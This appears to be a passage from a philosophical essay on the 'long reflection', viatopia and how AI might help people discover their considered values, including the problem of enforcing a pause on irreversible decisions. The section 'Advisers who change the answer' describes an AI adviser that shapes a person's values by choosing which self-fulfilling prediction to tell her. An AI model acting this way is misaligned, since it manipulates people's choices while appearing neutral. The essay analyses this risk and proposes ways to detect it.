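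Under this plan, programmers would build and start the AI, but everyone's extrapolated wishes would then guide it. It would leave options open wherever humanity's course depended on decisions people had not yet made. The plan has no fixed end, and the AI could rewrite or replace its own procedure if the extrapolated people wanted that. If their wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

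These precautions address some of the obvious fears. But if reflection leads people to disagree more, the AI would find little agreement to act on, and might do nothing beyond preventing a few disasters. That could still be very useful, though people would have to decide most of the future themselves. The plan also depends on solving the alignment problem, which Yudkowsky considered harder than deciding what the AI should aim for.

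Yudkowsky was wary of people overruling each other on the grounds that the other person would later agree. If someone has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, he thinks the friend should accept that answer, because we are bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to interfere with them for their own good. He thinks an AI needs different precautions, but people would still have to decide when to trust an AI that overruled them for this reason.

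### From the long reflection to viatopia

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill suggested that people do the reflecting themselves. In the "long reflection", humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what a good future would be. It would put off irreversible steps, such as locking in values or settling other stars, until it had worked this out. Everyone could take part, and no particular body would make the final decision.

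Estimates of how long the long reflection would take have varied widely. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, quotes MacAskill suggesting in 2018 that ten billion people might debate for 10,000 years, and on another occasion that it might take a million years. By 2026, people who worked on the idea were taking seriously the possibility that it might last only weeks or months, because AI could do much of the thinking. The proposal doesn't include a clear test of when to stop. People might all agree because they had found the answer, or because they had stopped hearing from anyone who disagreed.

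MacAskill now prefers the more general idea of viatopia, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows a good education will keep her options open. A viatopia should have things useful for almost any aim, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. It should also encourage people to reflect, help better arguments win, and keep many futures possible.

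MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which aims at a perfect final society, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks utopianism has a terrible record, because each generation's utopia tends to look awful to later generations. He has more sympathy for the problem-by-problem approach, but doubts that it would be enough once superintelligence brought many huge problems together. People might have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down until they were better prepared. Someone who considered only the most urgent problem might always choose the cures.

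MacAskill mostly leaves open who would decide. In an earlier description, quoted in the online essay *Why viatopia is important*, he said only that major decisions should come from "thoughtful, reflective processes". Some of his conditions could also conflict. He wants a wide range of futures to remain possible, but he wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. That stability is a mild form of lock-in, and people who thought the institutions unfair would have reason to object.

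MacAskill has suggested two ways a viatopia might begin. The country leading in AI could pause development for one month, which it might manage alone without losing its lead. By the end of that month, its leaders might see that they needed another, and later several more. Alternatively, once human-level AI existed and did what its makers intended, that country could invite every other country to a convention. The delegates would have a month to write a constitution on matters such as ownership of space and AI rights, but they could adopt a temporary one for a year and then renegotiate. Forethought presents this as a benign counterpart to a regime that uses ten years in power to secure the next 20.

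How long a pause lasts would depend heavily on the length of each extension. Suppose a pause starts at one month and the parties have a 90% chance of agreeing at each renewal. If they add one month each time, the pause has a 31% chance of lasting a year. If they double its total length each time, it has the same chance of lasting about 170 years. But longer extensions would mean fewer chances to stop a pause that was going badly, so people might reasonably refuse them until they trusted whoever was running it.

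### Leaving people to experiment

Goldstein and Salib doubt that any of this requires new institutions. They suggest that liberal societies have already been reflecting for centuries, since markets and elections let people keep revising their ideas of what is valuable. They therefore ask what new process supporters of the long reflection are proposing.

In one scenario, civilisation spreads over countless planets, some of which govern themselves with little outside interference. Planets belong to federations, and larger federations make fewer demands on their members, so large regions share only the basic rules needed for peaceful relations. John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living" could then take place on a much larger scale, with one planet banning machine companions and another giving its AIs the vote.

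In such a society, people would decide private matters for themselves, and voters would decide the rest. No one would have to postpone any particular decision, because the process would never end: later voters could undo a bad law, and buyers could stop buying a bad product. This works well where different futures suit different people, and it is less likely than a single authority to impose one mistake on everybody.

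Experimenting works much less well for decisions that people can't undo. Goldstein and Salib favour handing out property rights in space and letting trade correct the initial division. That would begin to settle who owns what long before people had experimented much. Trade can move a galaxy to someone who wants it more, but not to people who never had a share and have nothing to offer for it. A planet's decision to breed citizens who can't disagree with it would also be hard to reverse.

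Goldstein and Salib reply that elections, individual rights and the separation of powers exist partly to stop anyone from gaining permanent control. They also doubt that groups in a liberal society would choose to make bargains unbreakable, since contracts and laws already vary in how binding they are and how long they last. These are good reasons to think that voters would resist an obvious takeover, but weaker reasons to think they would resist thousands of separate irreversible choices, each of which looks like an ordinary use of somebody's freedom.

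### Which future self to trust

Even a perfect simulation of a person's reflection might not reveal what she wants. Suppose a woman asks an AI whether she would still eat meat after ideal reflection. In one simulation, the AI gives her every relevant fact without altering her feelings. In another, she works on a farm for a year. In a third, the AI removes her disgust because she thinks disgust is unreliable. If the three simulations give different answers, she has to decide which to believe.

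Torges agrees with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that there is no privileged procedure, so that it is "choices all the way down". The woman could try to combine the answers, but she would then have to choose a rule for combining them. Yudkowsky's solution was to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish. This helps if only one procedure passes that test, but several might pass, each by its own standard. A religious man might still approve of prayer after years of it, while years of sceptical argument might convince the same man that scepticism was the right method.

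This objection is weakest for simple mistakes. Nearly every reasonable procedure would have Fred take box B, and he would agree as soon as he saw the diamond. The objection is stronger when the simulated person has to settle conflicts between her own values, because facts about the diamond and the boxes don't determine which value should win. An AI could therefore do a lot of good by correcting people's factual errors while letting them settle conflicts between their values themselves.

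Torges distinguishes "learning", or reaching more accurate beliefs, from "becoming", or changing one's values and way of making decisions. AI could greatly speed up learning. If AI systems were repeatedly proved right about medicine or economics, most people would probably come to rely on them, as they already rely on doctors. But a person doesn't acquire new values just by hearing that she would have them after more reflection.

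This is why the man buying his wife a birthday present would probably ignore his wiser self, and doing so need not be a mistake. Suppose an AI tells him that after thousands of years of reflection he would want to replace everything he loves with supercomputers full of blissful minds. Torges thinks he could reasonably refuse, because he would have to live in that world with the values he has now. On this view, someone who defers to her future self on such questions gives control of her future to a person she may find extremely alien.

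Torges draws here on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative choice, which changes a person so much that she can't know beforehand what the result will be like for her. Having a first child is the usual example. Friends can tell a woman what parenthood is like, but their reports won't make her love a child she doesn't have. If the same is true of moral change, a large part of reflection has to happen at the speed of human life. That slow pace would matter because, in the earlier example, waiting for a lifetime of 80 years makes sense only if the chance that somebody else acts first stays at about 0.5% a year or less.

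Torges may underestimate how willing people are to trust someone who has already gone through a change. A smoker who enjoys every cigarette may still accept a former smoker's word that he will be glad to have stopped. People also sometimes want to become better in ways they can't yet appreciate, and they choose teachers for that reason. Trusting others in this way works best when the change is fairly small and many people have gone through it and described the results. No one has yet reflected for 1,000 years and described the results, though a simulation may be presented as speaking for someone who has.

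### Advisers who change the answer

A prediction can also influence the choice it describes. Forethought published Torges's essay with a note about an AI that tells a woman what she will decide. She may be so defiant that she does the opposite of whatever it says, so nothing it tells her about her choice can be true. Or only one prediction may remain true after she hears it, either because she would have made that choice anyway or because hearing the prediction caused her to make it.

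The worst case for finding out what someone wants is that several different predictions would each come true if the AI told her about them. She might become cynical if the AI predicts that, but generous if it predicts that instead. The AI would then in effect choose for her by choosing which prediction to mention. It wouldn't need to lie, and she might sincerely report afterwards that it had understood her perfectly.

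People could look for this kind of influence by assigning advisers at random. Suppose 1,000 people with similar views each spend a year discussing their plans with one of ten AI systems, which different teams have trained. If the people using one system mostly become religious and those using another mostly become hedonists, the advisers are shaping the preferences they are supposed to discover. If people reach similar conclusions whichever system they use, that would be somewhat reassuring, though all ten systems might have learned the same bias from the same books and websites.

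The option-value example shows how much damage this could do. After a long wait, people might feel 90% sure but be right only 60% of the time, because their advisers had persuaded them without informing them. Waiting would then be worth 68, which they could have had at the start, so any harm from the delay would be a pure loss, even though they would probably think the wait had been a success.

Torges proposes that AIs act more like coaches, friends or artists than like oracles. They could encourage people, warn them and show them other ways to live, while leaving them to make up their own minds. People would still have to tell a good influence from a bad one. Torges thinks they would have to judge an AI by how it treats them and not by results, since its influence may have changed what they count as a good result. They could look at whether it hides things, for example, or makes it hard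 to leave. Auditors might check some of this from the inside, but people would need a reason to trust the auditors.

### Enforcing a pause

People also have to stop others from acting while they think. If economic output grows by 3% a year, it will be about 370 times larger in 200 years. Goldstein and Salib, who put the figure at roughly 360, argue that a society can't spend those two centuries preparing for radical change unless it first blocks the change, which might mean banning even modest growth. They wonder whether supporters of a long reflection would also ban settling space and developing AI.

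Growth would have to end anyway during the longest proposed reflections. At 3% a year, output would multiply by 10⁷⁰ in about 5,500 years, and Hanson estimates that our galaxy has 10⁷⁰ atoms. A 10,000-year reflection would therefore have to take place mostly in an economy that had nearly stopped growing. The objection applies mainly to the first few centuries, when people could still grow richer and would have to accept a limit set by someone else.

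The limit could be narrower than a ban on growth. MacAskill's examples of what to postpone were locking in values and spreading across the stars, and people could build houses and cure diseases without doing either. Liberal societies already forbid some choices that a person can't take back, such as selling oneself into slavery. But the same technology can have both reversible and irreversible uses. Rockets that carry parts for a solar power station could also launch the first probes to other galaxies, so a government that banned the probes might have to inspect every rocket.

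A voluntary pause would be fragile. If 1,000 companies could launch probes and each had a 99.9% chance of holding back, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them did. Enforcing the pause would require an authority with inspectors everywhere and the power to overrule any state. Goldstein and Salib see a similar danger if an AI does all the reflecting in an hour. A government could force people to obey the AI's conclusions, which would be illiberal, or the AI could argue for them in public like anyone else. Goldstein and Salib suspect it would then struggle to persuade people of anything very strange.

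An authority strong enough to hold everyone back might never give up its power. If there were more than a one-in-three chance that it would impose a future worth 20, the people in the earlier example would do better to lock in A now, even with a 40% chance of being wrong. They could reduce the risk by making the authority's powers expire unless every region voted to renew them. But then a single impatient region could end the pause, and anyone hoping to claim the nearest stars would know the expiry date in advance and could prepare to launch then.
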